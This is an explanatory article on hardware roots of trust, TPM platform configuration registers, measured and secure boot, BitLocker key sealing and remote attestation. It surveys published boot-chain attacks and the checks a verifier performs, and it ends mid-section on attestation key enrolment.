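# Hardware roots of trust, measured boot and remote attestation

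## What is a hardware root of trust, and why does a computer need one?

A hardware root of trust, also called an anchor, is a small part of a computer that designers assume works correctly, and every later check of the machine's software depends on it. It may be a separate security chip, an isolated region of the main processor, or a short piece of start-up code built permanently into a chip. An anchor lets a laptop withhold its disk key if someone has tampered with the start-up software, and it lets an employer check over the network what software a machine has loaded before giving it access to sensitive files.

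A computer needs a hardware root of trust because its reports about itself pass through its operating system, the program that controls the memory, the disk and the screen. An attacker who has taken over the operating system can make it report whatever a healthy one would. Parno, McCune and Perrig (2010) illustrated the problem on a pair of lecture slides, in which a user asks "Safe?" of a clean machine and of one with a malicious operating system, and gets "Yes!" from both. Antivirus software has the same problem because it reads files through the same operating system.

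The evidence therefore has to come from something below the operating system. The next layer down is the bootloader, the short program that fetches the operating system from disk. Below that is the firmware, software that is stored on the circuit board and sets up the hardware. An attacker may be able to alter either of them, so each would need something else to check it. McCune, Perrig and colleagues, in *Turtles All The Way Down*, compared this to the story of a world that rests on an endless stack of turtles, and argued that users need one initial turtle to accept as an axiom. They had in mind a USB fob with a red and a green light, separate from the computer it checks. The only reason they could offer for trusting the fob was certification by its maker or a third party, which they did not find satisfactory.

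Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1996), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, wrote the same argument as an induction. Their design, AEGIS, divides start-up into numbered levels. Let *I*ᵢ be true when level *i* is intact, and let *V*ᵢ(*L*ᵢ₊₁) be true when level *i* has checked the next level and the check has succeeded. Then:

*I*₀ = True

*I*ᵢ₊₁ = *I*ᵢ ∧ *V*ᵢ(*L*ᵢ₊₁)

A level is sound if the level below it is sound and has checked it before handing over control. A successful check by a corrupted level proves nothing, which is why *I*ᵢ appears on the right-hand side. Applied step by step, the rule makes the soundness of the operating system depend on *I*₀, which nothing in the system establishes. Arbaugh and his co-authors set *I*₀ to true by assuming that the motherboard, the processor and part of the built-in firmware were uncompromised, because the adversary was "unable or unwilling"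 to replace them. A hardware root of trust occupies level 0. Its soundness is still assumed, but the assumption is easier to believe because software that runs later cannot easily rewrite the root.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

The checks rely on standard cryptography, starting with the *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called the hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. Changing a single character of the file gives an entirely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 digest. Someone who has the right digest for a bootloader can therefore recognise that bootloader without keeping a copy. In this field, a *measurement* is a digest that the machine computes from a piece of code or configuration before the code runs.

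A *digital signature* shows who approved a file. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that they keep secret and a public key that they publish. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over the file, and anyone with the public key can check that signature but cannot forge a new one. A valid signature proves only that someone who controls the private key signed those exact bytes. It does not show that a program is free of bugs, since companies often sign programs that have them.

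The checker still has to find out whose public key it is. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, such as a genuine chip from a named factory. Someone else may have certified the issuer's own key, and so on up a *certificate chain* to a root key that the checker already holds and accepts without further proof. Like the regress of the turtles, this chain ends in an assumption, usually that a manufacturer guards its root key well.

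A *nonce* is a random number that a checker uses once. A report's signature remains valid even after the machine changes, so an attacker could save a machine's accurate report on Monday, infect the machine on Tuesday and send Monday's report again. If the checker sends a new nonce with each request and accepts only a signed report that contains it, the attacker can't reuse Monday's report.

### What "trusted" means

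The *trusted computing base* of a system is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, so its boundary depends on the claim. If the claim is that one user of a shared computer cannot read another's files, the base includes the processor, the core of the operating system and the login program, but it should not include a video player. The base can be much smaller if the claim is that a report of the machine's start-up is accurate. Size matters because people can check a few thousand lines of code for flaws far more thoroughly than a few million. Arbaugh and his co-authors complained that designers of secure systems often just declared all the start-up code trusted, which they thought was unnecessary and gave users a false sense of security.

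A "trusted" component is one that a system relies on, even if it isn't "trustworthy", meaning that it deserves that reliance. The *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), published by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, is the standard reference. It defines the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip, or firmware acting as one, that stores measurements and keys and signs reports about them. The specification uses "trust" to mean an expectation of behaviour, giving the example that we expect a bank to behave like a bank and a thief to behave like a thief. It defines a root of trust as a component that must behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". The term does not imply that the component is trustworthy.

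The reasons to trust an anchor must come from outside the machine. The Trusted Computing Group cites expert technical evaluation, certificates that identify the maker and the level of evaluation, and the platform manufacturer's reputation. These are all judgements about people and companies, so a buyer who doubts the manufacturer gets little help from a certificate that the same manufacturer signed.

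### Secure boot, measured boot and remote attestation

Suppose an attacker gets hold of a laptop for ten minutes and replaces its bootloader with a version that copies the owner's disk password.

Under *secure boot*, each stage of start-up runs the next only if it has an accepted signature. The firmware checks the altered bootloader, finds no valid signature and does not run it. Phones commonly work this way. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes a chain in which each step checks that Apple has signed the next. If a stage fails to load or verify, the owner has to connect the device to a computer and restore it to factory settings. AEGIS also replaced the failed component with a clean copy, fetched from a memory card in the machine or from a trusted computer on the network. Its designers had in mind network switches and commercial servers, where an attacker can do harm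 just by preventing a machine from starting.

Under *measured boot*, each stage records a hash of the next stage and then runs it, even if it has been altered. The altered bootloader therefore still starts and steals the password. But before running it, the firmware computed its digest and sent that to the TPM, which recorded it in a platform configuration register (PCR). Software can extend a PCR with further hashes but cannot write to it directly, so even an attacker who controls the laptop cannot replace the recorded digest with the clean bootloader's.

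*Remote attestation* reports that record to another party. The employer's server sends a nonce, the TPM signs the recorded measurements together with the nonce (the signed statement is called a *quote*), and the server compares the measurements with the ones it expects. It finds an unknown bootloader and refuses the connection. McCune and his co-authors identified a gap in this arrangement using the example of a bank and its customer. The bank can refuse service to an infected computer, but it can't safely warn the customer, because the malware controls the screen and can display a false success message and a fake login page.

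Whether start-up code blocks unexpected software or just records what runs also determines who decides which software is acceptable. The Trusted Computing Group reasons that if the first start-up code runs only software with an expected measurement, the platform's manufacturer remains the authority for everything that follows, whoever wrote it. If the start-up code records the measurement and runs the software regardless, the verifier must decide, and so needs to know which digests belong to acceptable software and which to malicious or vulnerable versions. This is difficult for a PC with firmware and drivers from many suppliers.

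Secure boot will accept an old bootloader with a known vulnerability until someone revokes it, because its signature is still valid. Measured boot records a digest from which a verifier can recognise the old version. Where revocation matters, the specification recommends recording both the signer's identity and the digest. A machine can use secure boot and measured boot together.

### Measuring, storing and reporting

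The specification requires three roots of trust to support attestation. The root of trust for *measurement* takes the first measurement and sends it to be stored. On a PC, this is normally the main processor while it executes the first instructions after a reset. The root of trust for *storage*, which is the TPM's shielded memory, keeps measurements and keys where other software cannot tamper with them. The root of trust for *reporting* signs statements about what is stored, using a key that a verifier can trace to a genuine TPM.

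The measuring is thus normally done outside the TPM. The TPM receives digests but does not inspect the computer's memory to see whether they match the code that is about to run. If corrupted start-up code sends the digest of a clean program and then runs a different one, the TPM will store the false digest and later sign it with a valid signature. The specification also lists two connections among the parts that must be trusted, one between the start-up code's storage and the motherboard, and the other between the processor and the TPM. It also provides for a "platform certificate", in which the manufacturer or another authority vouches that a particular TPM is physically bound to a particular machine.

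### The forms an anchor takes

A *discrete TPM* is a separate chip with a small processor and memory, connected to the rest of the computer by a slow bus. The host computer can write to the chip's input buffer but cannot otherwise change what the chip holds.

A *firmware TPM* is code that does the same work on the main processor, in a protected mode. *fTPM* (Raj, Saroiu and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that Microsoft shipped in millions of Windows phones and tablets. This version uses TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides execution into a "secure world" and a "normal world". An extra bit accompanies every memory access, and the hardware blocks the normal world from accessing the secure world's memory. The processor always starts in the secure world, so the firmware can set up the TPM code before the operating system loads.

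TrustZone isolates running code well, but Raj and his co-authors found that its specification did not require secure storage, a protected source of randomness or a counter that survives restarts, all of which a dedicated chip has. Encrypting the TPM's data and leaving it on the ordinary disk is not enough, because the encryption key also needs a safe place and an attacker can replace the encrypted file with an older copy, undoing whatever the TPM has recorded since. The team added some trusted hardware, accepted some design compromises and slightly changed the meaning of a few TPM commands. The resulting TPM was much faster than a chip, and they described its security as "similar, although not identical" to a chip's.

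*Microsoft Pluton*, a separate security processor on the same piece of silicon as the main processor cores, sits between these designs. According to Sakib's *Understanding the Microsoft Pluton security processor* (2025), it has its own core, read-only memory, working memory and random number generator, and the main cores reach it through a single hardened interface. It can act as the computer's TPM or work beside a discrete one. It protects keys and measurements but does not control which operating system runs, so something else must still take the first measurement. Pluton's firmware comes directly from Microsoft, which delivers updates through Windows Update. Owners get repairs quickly this way, but for as long as they use the machine they also depend on whoever can sign an update.

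The simplest anchor is a *boot ROM*, start-up code in read-only memory, together with a public key for checking the next stage. Apple fixes the code, including its own root key, when the chip is made, and calls it "implicitly trusted". Other chips keep the key in fuses, memory cells that a manufacturer can program only once, so a device maker who buys such a chip can burn in its own key. In Microchip's *Immutable ROM Code Bootloader*, the ROM code checks the one-time-programmable memory, reads the key material and enforces the security policy stored there. Trusted Firmware-A's *Trusted Board Boot*, a document on start-up firmware for Arm processors, allows the hardware to hold just a hash of the root public key. The full key can then come with the firmware, and the start-up code accepts it if its hash matches. A boot ROM and its key are enough for secure boot, but attestation also needs somewhere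 to keep measurements and a key to sign them, so many computers also have a TPM.

### Origins

AEGIS, presented at an IEEE security symposium in May 1997, was an attempt to bring secure boot to the ordinary IBM PC. Arbaugh and his co-authors credited Bennet Yee with the first account of a secure boot process, but Yee's design gave control first to a cryptographic coprocessor, which would have required a new architecture for most computers. AEGIS needed a cheap memory board and changes to the firmware. From benchmarks on a 90-megahertz Pentium, its designers estimated that the checks would add about 0.17 seconds to start-up. Work on coprocessors continued, notably at IBM, whose 4758 was a self-contained secure computer on a plug-in card. McCune and colleagues later grouped the 4758 with AEGIS among the designs that characterise a machine by all the software it has loaded since its last restart,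 which is still how measured boot works.

In 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, the forerunner of the Trusted Computing Group. The first TPM to reach users, version 1.1b, followed in 2003. Many people disliked the idea. Raj and colleagues recall that they saw the TPM as a device for enforcing copy protection and taking control of computers away from their owners. Version 1.2 became the international standard ISO/IEC 11889 in 2009, but it tied manufacturers to SHA-1, a hash function that cryptographers came to consider weak. It also had no agreed reference implementation, so its chips behaved in slightly different ways. TPM 2.0 allowed a choice of algorithms and came with reference code. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*, it became ISO/IEC 11889:2015, and the group has since updated its own specification,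 reaching version 185 in March 2026. That version adds signature and encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers, according to the group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026). The group says more than a billion devices include its technologies.

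## How does a computer record what it has booted?

A PC measures dozens of pieces of code and configuration as it starts, but a typical TPM has only 24 PCRs. Each PCR therefore has to represent a series of measurements in one fixed-length value.

### The extend rule

Software changes a PCR through an operation called *extend*. The TPM appends the new measurement to the register's current value, hashes the two together and stores the result in place of the old value:

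PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars mean joining two strings of bits. The PCRs that record start-up begin at zero when the computer resets. No command can remove a measurement until the next reset.

A toy hash shows the arithmetic, though it has none of a real hash's security:

h(old, new) = (10·old + 7·new + 3) mod 97

Here "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. Suppose a computer loads three programs whose measurements are 12, 45 and 9. The register starts at 0, so the first step gives 0 + 84 + 3 = 87. The second gives 870 + 315 + 3 = 1,188, which leaves a remainder of 24. The third gives 240 + 63 + 3 = 306, which leaves a remainder of 15.

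| Measurements, in order | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 45, 9 | 87 | 24 | 15 |
| 45, 12, 9 | 27 | 66 | 47 |
| 12, 46, 9 | 87 | 31 | 85 |

If an altered bootloader changed 45 to 46, the final value would change from 15 to 85. Loading the same programs in a different order also changes the final value, because the rule treats the old value and the new measurement differently. The order matters for security because a program that runs early can interfere with everything that loads after it.

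The toy hash is easy to attack. The register holds 31 after the altered bootloader, and the attacker wants it to end at 15. They need a number *m* for which 10·31 + 7*m* + 3 leaves a remainder of 15, and solving gives *m* = 96. Extending the register with 96 instead of 9 hides the change. With SHA-256, finding such a value is infeasible in practice, so an attacker whose code has already been recorded in the register cannot return it to the clean value.

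### The event log

The final value of a PCR can be used to check a list of measurements, but not to reconstruct it. The firmware therefore keeps an *event log* in ordinary memory. Each time it extends a PCR, it adds an entry with the PCR's number, the digest and usually a description of what it measured.

This log is unprotected, so malware that controls the operating system can rewrite it. A checker can still use the log by replaying it. They start from zero, apply the extend rule to each logged digest in turn and compare the result with the PCR. Suppose the computer in the example ran the altered bootloader, and the attacker then changed the log entry from 46 to 45. The replay gives 15, but the register holds 85, so the checker rejects the log. The attacker can make the check fail by spoiling the log, but cannot make a false list of digests match. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client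 Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), the standard for what PC firmware must measure, therefore uses the PCRs to validate the log and never the other way round.

Once the replay succeeds, the log is more useful than the PCR value alone, because a checker can look up each digest separately and accept a machine that loaded two harmless drivers in an unusual order.

### From power-on to the kernel

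The same specification assigns the registers as follows, leaving numbers 17 to 22 for a second kind of start-up measurement.

| PCR | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| 0 | The first code, the rest of the motherboard's firmware and its built-in drivers |
| 1 | Configuration of the motherboard and its firmware |
| 2 | Drivers and programs from other suppliers, such as those on plug-in cards |
| 3 | Configuration of those drivers and programs |
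| 4 | The bootloader, and each attempt to boot |
| 5 | Configuration of the bootloader, and the disk's partition table |
| 6 | Whatever the manufacturer chooses |
| 7 | The secure boot policy |
| 8–15 | Measurements made by or for the operating system |
| 16 and 23 | Debugging, and support for applications |

TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, which documents an open-source PC firmware, suggests remembering the first six platform configuration registers (PCRs) as even numbers for code and odd numbers for configuration.

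After a reset, the processor first runs the part of the firmware called the *static root of trust for measurement*, "static" because it runs only when the whole machine resets. This code records its own version in PCR 0 and then measures the rest of the motherboard's firmware into the same register. Because the TPM is slow, the processor does most of the hashing and sends the TPM only the digests.

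The firmware next looks for *option ROMs*, which are small drivers stored on plug-in cards. These drivers let the firmware use a graphics or network card before the operating system has loaded. The firmware measures each driver into PCR 2 before running it. If the device is built into the motherboard and its driver came with the manufacturer's firmware, the firmware measures the driver into PCR 0 instead. This keeps measurements of the manufacturer's code separate from those of everyone else's.

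PCR 7 records whether secure boot is on and which keys and signatures the firmware accepts or rejects. When the firmware checks a program's signature, it also extends PCR 7 with the certificate it used.

Before the firmware first tries to boot, it extends a fixed value, called a *separator*, into its registers to mark the end of its own part of the record. The firmware can keep a secret from the operating system by sealing it to the value a PCR has before the separator, because no later program can obtain the secret after the separator is added. If an error prevents the early measurements, the firmware extends a different value to mark the failure.

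The firmware then measures the bootloader into PCR 4 and runs it. After that, how the registers are used depends on the operating system. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists how Linux software uses them in practice. GRUB, a common bootloader, measures its commands and the command line of the kernel (the core of the operating system) into PCR 8. It measures every file it reads, including the kernel, into PCR 9. The kernel also measures its temporary startup file system into PCR 9. Once Linux is running, its Integrity Measurement Architecture can continue measuring files into PCR 10, and it keeps its own log. Some newer systems pack the kernel and its startup files into a single program and measure the parts into PCR 11, whose expected value the vendor can calculate in advance.

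An unchanged computer should produce the same PCR values at every start, so the firmware has to leave out of its measurements any data that can change between starts. TianoCore's examples include the clock, the fan speed and the battery level. The firmware must also hash a program before adjusting it to run at a particular memory address, because that address can differ from one start to the next. It should also leave out serial numbers for privacy, although the UAPI Group reports that the measurements in PCR 1 typically include them.

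### Three conditions for a trustworthy record

Kauer, in *OSLO* (2007), set out what has to be true for such a chain of hashes to mean anything:

1. The first code to run after a reset is trustworthy, and nobody can replace it with code that is not.
2. Nobody can reset the PCRs without passing control to trusted code.
3. No code runs unmeasured between the links of the chain.

Kauer, at the Technical University of Dresden, then tested the hardware and software of the time and found all three conditions violated.

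To attack the first code that runs, Kauer used an HP nx6325 business notebook, whose BIOS firmware installed updates without checking for a signature. He found the routine that sends commands to the TPM and flipped one bit in it, changing the value in a comparison from 4 to 20 (hexadecimal 14), so that the routine returned an error instead of passing commands on. He installed the altered BIOS through the normal update procedure, and after the restart the TPM was in its power-on state, with no measurements in it. Malicious software that ran later could extend the empty registers with the digests of a clean system.

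Kauer reset the PCRs by using a piece of wire to connect the TPM's reset pin to ground while the computer was running. Most TPMs of the period sat on a bus called Low Pin Count, which has a separate line for the reset signal. He first disconnected the pin from the bus because the keyboard controller was receiving the same signal. After he reloaded the driver and sent a start-up command, every PCR was back at its default. He used TPMs on plug-in boards, but presumed that the attack would work on any TPM in a similar way. He acknowledged that the Trusted Computing Group did not claim to protect against hardware attacks. The group's 2023 specification forbids manufacturers from allowing a TPM reset without a reset of the whole machine, but this rule does not stop a thief from rewiring the hardware.

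All three publicly available bootloaders that used a TPM left code unmeasured. IBM Japan's version of GRUB loaded each file twice, once to unpack and run it and once to hash it. An attacker who controlled the disk or the network connection could supply a malicious copy to run and a clean one to hash. Kauer's earlier bootloader had the same flaw. He attributed it to GRUB's structure, because GRUB unpacks a kernel while loading it and the easiest way to add measurement is to read the file again. A modified version of LILO, another Linux bootloader, hashed the main part of the kernel file but not the set-up code at its beginning, which also ran. TrustedGRUB hashed data as it arrived from the disk, which avoided the double reading, but when it started from a hard disk it failed to record its own code, so the PCR for that code stayed at zero.

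None of this required breaking a hash function or exploiting a subtle programming error. Kauer's finding about the BIOS had a drawback for an attacker, because a machine with empty registers looks odd until something fills them in.

### A firmware that vouched for its own infection

Six years later, Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues at the American research organisation MITRE showed how malware inside the BIOS could supply the expected measurement. For *Problems with the Static Root of Trust for Measurement* (2013), they analysed the firmware of a Dell Latitude E6400, a laptop released in 2008.

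The team first found that the unmodified firmware measured very little. PCR 0 should reflect all the manufacturer's start-up code. On the E6400 it reflected only the first 64 bytes of each of 42 compressed modules and two slices of 8 bytes, a total of 2,704 bytes out of about 1.7 million, or 0.16 per cent. The largest module was about 169,000 bytes long. A module's opening bytes include its size, and the team supposed that Dell's developers expected any change to the module to alter those bytes. PCRs 1, 2 and 3 all held the same value, a pattern that had puzzled the team on many of their organisation's machines. The firmware had extended each of these registers with the hash of a single byte, the last one in the BIOS, so they did not reflect the laptop's settings or its plug-in cards.

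The team then wrote two pieces of demonstration malware. The "tick" is a 51-byte patch to the code that measures the BIOS. Just before that code sends its digest to the TPM, the patch substitutes the precomputed digest of a clean BIOS. Any signed report of PCR 0 then contains the value expected from a clean machine. With the tick in place, an attacker can alter other parts of the BIOS without changing PCR 0.

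The team also built a "flea", which survives the BIOS update an owner might install to remove the tick. On the E6400, the old firmware writes the new version to the flash chip, so the flea can wait for an update, identify the incoming version, patch it in memory and then let the update continue. The new BIOS is already infected when it first runs, and it also reports a clean PCR 0.

The Trusted Computing Group's specification for PCs required the first code to be "immutable", but defined this to mean that only an agent and method approved by the manufacturer may change the code. The team's laptop came with a BIOS version that had no option to require signed updates. The next version added one, although the older version also had flaws that could have let an attacker bypass such a check. The E6400 was an old design by 2013, and the team assumed that newer machines had fixed some of these problems.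 They looked only briefly at other manufacturers' measuring code, where they saw similar gaps.

Few customers could have noticed this, because manufacturers did not publish the PCR values that a clean machine should have. Organisations instead measured a computer they presumed clean and treated the result as correct. On the E6400, that procedure would have recorded the one-byte hashes as the expected values.

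### Protecting the first code

One defense against these attacks is to have the processor check the first firmware before running it. Intel's version is Boot Guard. According to TianoCore's *Additional Control Flows*, the processor's built-in microcode finds and runs a small module signed by Intel, which checks the *initial boot block*, the first part of the computer maker's firmware. The initial boot block then checks the rest.

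*Intel® Boot Guard* describes how a chain of keys gives the computer maker authority over the initial boot block. The chipset holds a hash that the Intel module uses to check a file called the key manifest. The key manifest contains a key for checking a second file, the boot policy manifest, which contains the expected hash of the initial boot block. Both files are stored in the ordinary flash chip, where an attacker may be able to alter them, but an altered file fails its check. The manufacturer sets the chipset's hash in one-time fuses, so neither malware nor the owner can substitute another key later.

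Boot Guard can verify the first firmware, measure it, or do both. As Slim Bootloader's *Boot Guard* explains, measuring alone does not stop the computer when something is wrong. When Boot Guard measures, the Intel module rather than the firmware can make the first entry in PCR 0. A tick in the initial boot block would then run only after it had been measured, too late to hide itself, whereas verification would prevent it from running.

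AMD's equivalent is Platform Secure Boot. In a statement published by ServeTheHome, AMD says fuses in the processor permanently bind it to the computer maker's signing key. The protection depends on the maker setting those fuses. IOActive (2024) found them unset on a Lenovo IdeaPad 1 and on every other vulnerable system it identified. The IdeaPad's firmware also lacked the signing key and signature needed for the check, which suggested to the researchers that the manufacturer had turned the feature off when building the firmware.

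These checks do not fix flaws in the manufacturer's firmware. Dell itself had written the code that skipped more than 99 per cent of the E6400's BIOS. Firmware updates also need protection. Intel sells a companion feature, BIOS Guard, that stops most of the existing firmware, where the flea operated, from writing updates. However, Intel's signed modules then become part of the trusted computing base, and they run with high privileges.

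### Starting the measurement late

Kauer's solution was to stop relying on the BIOS for the measurement. Some processors can start a new chain long after power-on, using a *dynamic root of trust for measurement*. AMD's version is the skinit instruction, and Intel's is part of Trusted Execution Technology (TXT).

When software executes skinit, the processor does the following as a single operation that nothing can interrupt:

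1. It puts itself into a known state.
2. It loads a small program, the secure loader, into its cache.
3. It resets PCR 17 to zero and sends the secure loader to the TPM, which extends PCR 17 with its hash.
4. It jumps to the secure loader.

The secure loader then measures the operating system before starting it. This chain no longer includes whatever ran earlier, such as option ROMs or a buggy bootloader. In Intel's design, the processor first checks and runs a module signed by Intel, which then measures the operating system's launch code.

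Grounding the reset pin does not defeat this arrangement. An ordinary TPM reset sets every bit of PCR 17 to one (written as −1), and only special signals from the processor and chipset can set the register to zero. An attacker who resets the chip with a wire therefore starts from the wrong value and cannot extend it to the right one. But the TPM relies on the hardware that controls the bus and does not check where the signals come from. Kauer cited earlier work suggesting that someone who took over the bus could imitate a dynamic start.

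Kauer's secure loader, OSLO, had 1,534 lines of code and took up about 4 kilobytes. GRUB had 19,600 lines, and an HP notebook's BIOS took up 1,024 kilobytes. To keep OSLO small, Kauer wrote a slow hash routine. It took 0.315 seconds to hash a Linux kernel and its start-up files, compared with 0.084 seconds for an optimised routine.

The BIOS still matters after a dynamic start because its code for *system management mode* stays in memory. In this highly privileged state, the processor interrupts the operating system to run firmware, for example to control power. The BIOS also supplies the ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system and can contain code. Kauer recommended that the operating system measure both the system management mode code and the ACPI tables.

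Butterworth and colleagues considered the dependence more serious than Kauer did. They pointed to two attacks by the security firm Invisible Things Lab. In one, altered ACPI tables caused an attacker's code to run inside the freshly measured environment. In the other, an attacker with access to system management mode broke into a system started through TXT. Intel had planned a separate monitor to confine system management code but had long left its specification unpublished, and the team expected most systems using TXT to remain vulnerable for some time.

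Another gap is that many devices can write to memory without going through the processor, which OSLO did not yet block. Kauer found that the obvious way to turn on AMD's protection briefly let a malicious device change the protection settings before they took effect. A secure loader also has to make sure that the operating system it hashes is in the computer's main memory. If it is in a device's own memory, the device can return one version for hashing and another for running, a mismatch that early bootloaders also allowed.

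A dynamic start leaves a lot of code out of the record, but a bad BIOS can still do harm. The Trusted Computing Group treats the static and dynamic chains as independent, with only the TPM in common, and expects some checkers will want to see both.

### Sealing a disk key to the record

A computer can use its PCRs without reporting them to anyone. In *sealing*, the TPM encrypts a secret and releases it only if selected PCRs hold the expected values. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, uses sealing to protect its keys. According to Microsoft, one key encrypts the data and a second, the volume master key, encrypts the first. The TPM seals the volume master key.

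SCRT's *A Deep Dive into TPM-based BitLocker Drive Encryption* (2023) shows that the disk stores, alongside the encrypted keys, a list of the PCRs to check and a digest of their expected values. At start-up the firmware makes its usual measurements, and the Windows boot manager then requests the key from the TPM. If the PCRs match the digest, the TPM unseals the key and Windows starts without the owner typing anything. After receiving the key, the boot manager extends PCR 11, which Neodyme explains prevents any later program from obtaining the key from the TPM.

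With secure boot on, BitLocker normally uses PCRs 7 and 11. An attacker who replaces the boot manager with an unsigned one must turn secure boot off to run it. This changes PCR 7, so the TPM does not release the key. Without secure boot, BitLocker uses PCRs 0, 2, 4 and 11, which cover the firmware, the option ROMs and the boot manager directly. It also falls back on these PCRs if a plug-in card loads its own driver during start-up, according to Microsoft's *BitLocker drive encryption in Windows 11 for OEMs*.

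Sealing protects a key only if the measurements can be trusted. An attacker who can reset the TPM and extend it with the digests of a clean boot will get the key, so Kauer concluded that BitLocker could not provide secure TPM-based encryption on the machines of 2007. A thief may also try to read the key as it travels from the TPM to the processor.

The same strictness can lock out a legitimate owner. The TPM compares only digests and does not use the event log, so it cannot distinguish the manufacturer's security fix from an attacker's implant. If BitLocker relies on PCR 0, a firmware update changes that register and the TPM does not release the key. The computer then enters recovery mode and requires a 48-digit recovery password or a key file on a USB drive. Either one decrypts a separate copy of the volume master key without the TPM, but an owner who has lost both cannot recover the data.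 Microsoft lists smaller events that can also trigger recovery, including putting another drive first in the boot order, inserting a new card and letting a laptop's battery run flat.

The usual remedy is to suspend BitLocker before the update. Windows then writes an unprotected key to the disk, and this key can decrypt the volume master key. After the restart, Windows seals the volume master key to the new PCR values and erases the unprotected key. Until then, anyone who takes the disk can read it.

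Using PCR 7 avoids much of this trouble. It records the secure boot policy and the certificate used to verify each accepted program, rather than the program's own digest. Its value therefore stays the same when the computer loads a new boot manager signed under the same certificate, or an old, flawed one that nobody has revoked.

Changing the certificate is harder. The secure boot certificates on most Windows computers were due to start expiring in June 2026, and Microsoft began moving these computers to a boot manager signed under a 2023 certificate. Microsoft's *April 14, 2026—KB5083769* (2026) warned that a limited number of computers might ask for the recovery key at the first restart after that month's update. On these machines, an administrator had forced BitLocker to use PCR 7 although Windows reported that this was not possible. Owners had to enter the key only once. Microsoft then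 stopped such machines from installing the new boot manager and urged administrators to remove the setting so that the machines could keep receiving secure boot protections.

The UAPI Group describes a sealing policy under which the TPM releases a secret for any PCR values signed with a chosen key, rather than for one fixed set of values. A Linux vendor can calculate what PCR 11 will hold after the next kernel update and sign that value in advance, so the owner's disk unlocks after the update without a recovery key. Anyone who holds the signing key can also approve a malicious kernel this way.

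## How does a distant party check that record?

With sealing, the computer's own TPM compares the PCR values with a stored digest. An employer deciding whether to admit a laptop to its network has to make the comparison outside the laptop, using data that arrives through the laptop's operating system, so the TPM signs the PCR values before they leave the chip.

### The exchange, message by message

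The machine that reports is called the *attester*. The *verifier* judges the report, and the *relying party* acts on the judgement, for example by opening or refusing a connection. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, set out the exchange for routers, switches and firewalls. It works in much the same way for a laptop:

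1. The verifier generates a random nonce and sends it to the attester, with a list of the PCRs it wants to see.
2. Software on the attester passes the nonce and the list to the TPM, which signs a quote with its *attestation key*.
3. The attester returns the quote and its event log. The verifier also needs a certificate for the attestation key, unless it already has the key on file.
4. The verifier checks what it has received and decides whether the machine is acceptable.

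A tutorial by the open-source project tpm2-software (2020) lists the contents of a quote. Leaving out a few minor fields, it is:

quote = Sign_AK(marker, nonce, clock, reset count, firmware version, PCR list, H(PCR values))

AK is the attestation key. The marker is a fixed number that shows the TPM itself created the structure. The reset count lets a verifier detect a restart between two quotes. The quote contains a single digest of the selected PCR values, so the verifier has to get the values separately or calculate them from the event log.

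The toy computer from the previous section shows what each check is for. Its register ends at 15 after a clean start and at 85 after loading the altered bootloader. Suppose the altered bootloader has run, the attacker controls the operating system, and the verifier sends the nonce 7301. A genuine quote would cover 85 and 7301, but the attacker wants the verifier to believe the register holds 15.

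The attacker could write a false quote containing 15 and 7301 and sign it with a key generated for the purpose. This works against a verifier that doesn't check the signature, or that checks it without establishing whose key was used.

A verifier that does not check for the marker can accept a false quote signed by a genuine attestation key. Such keys are normally *restricted*, which means the TPM uses them to sign only structures it has built itself and outside data that it has confirmed does not begin with the marker. Malware can therefore get the TPM to sign data that looks like a quote in every respect except the marker. The program tpm2_checkquote, part of a common set of Linux tools, did not check for the marker. In *CVE-2024-29038*, Red Hat warned that an attacker could create arbitrary quote data that the program might not detect, and rated the flaw's severity 4.4 out of 10. Gatica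 (2024) reports in *Bug 2278071 (CVE-2024-29038)* that version 5.7 of the tools fixed it.

If the verifier does not compare nonces, the attacker can send a quote that the TPM signed last week, when the register held 15. A matching nonce isn't quite enough, because the attacker could obtain a quote for 7301 while the machine is still clean, restart it with the altered bootloader and send the stored quote hours later. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore have the verifier reject any answer that takes longer than a set time.

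The verifier must also check that the quote covers the PCRs it asked for. Otherwise the attacker can request a quote for other PCRs, which the altered bootloader did not affect.

If the verifier does not replay the log against the quoted value, an attacker can attach a false log that lists only clean measurements. The verifier should also look up the digests and ignore the names beside them, because in many log entries the PCR protects only the digest. In those entries, an attacker can label the digest of a malicious program as the manufacturer's bootloader, and the replay will still match the quoted value.

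Finally, the verifier compares the logged measurements with *reference values*, the measurements it expects from acceptable software. Without this check, the verifier would admit a compromised machine that sent an accurate quote and log, even though the log included the malware's measurements. A later section explains where reference values come from.

A verifier can skip the log when the PCR already holds a known good value. An unfamiliar value is harder to interpret because one register may mix important events with trivial ones. Fedorkow and colleagues give the example of a machine that started from a removable drive, which some administrators would treat as a security violation and others as an authorised repair. They require the verifier to have a written policy for such discrepancies but leave its contents to the owner.

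A fresh nonce proves that the TPM signed the quote recently, but the measurements in it may be much older. A server that started three weeks ago will report what it loaded then. One remedy is to send the nonce before a restart, so that the machine includes it with the evidence it collects afterwards. The draft standard *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026) allows for this. It also describes streaming, in which the verifier subscribes to a machine and receives new evidence continuously.

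### Tying the attestation key to a genuine TPM

All of these checks fail if an attacker holds the private half of the attestation key. The best opportunity for this is at enrolment, when a verifier first records a machine's key. The attacker can generate a key pair in ordinary software, present the public half as belonging to a TPM, and then sign any quotes they like.

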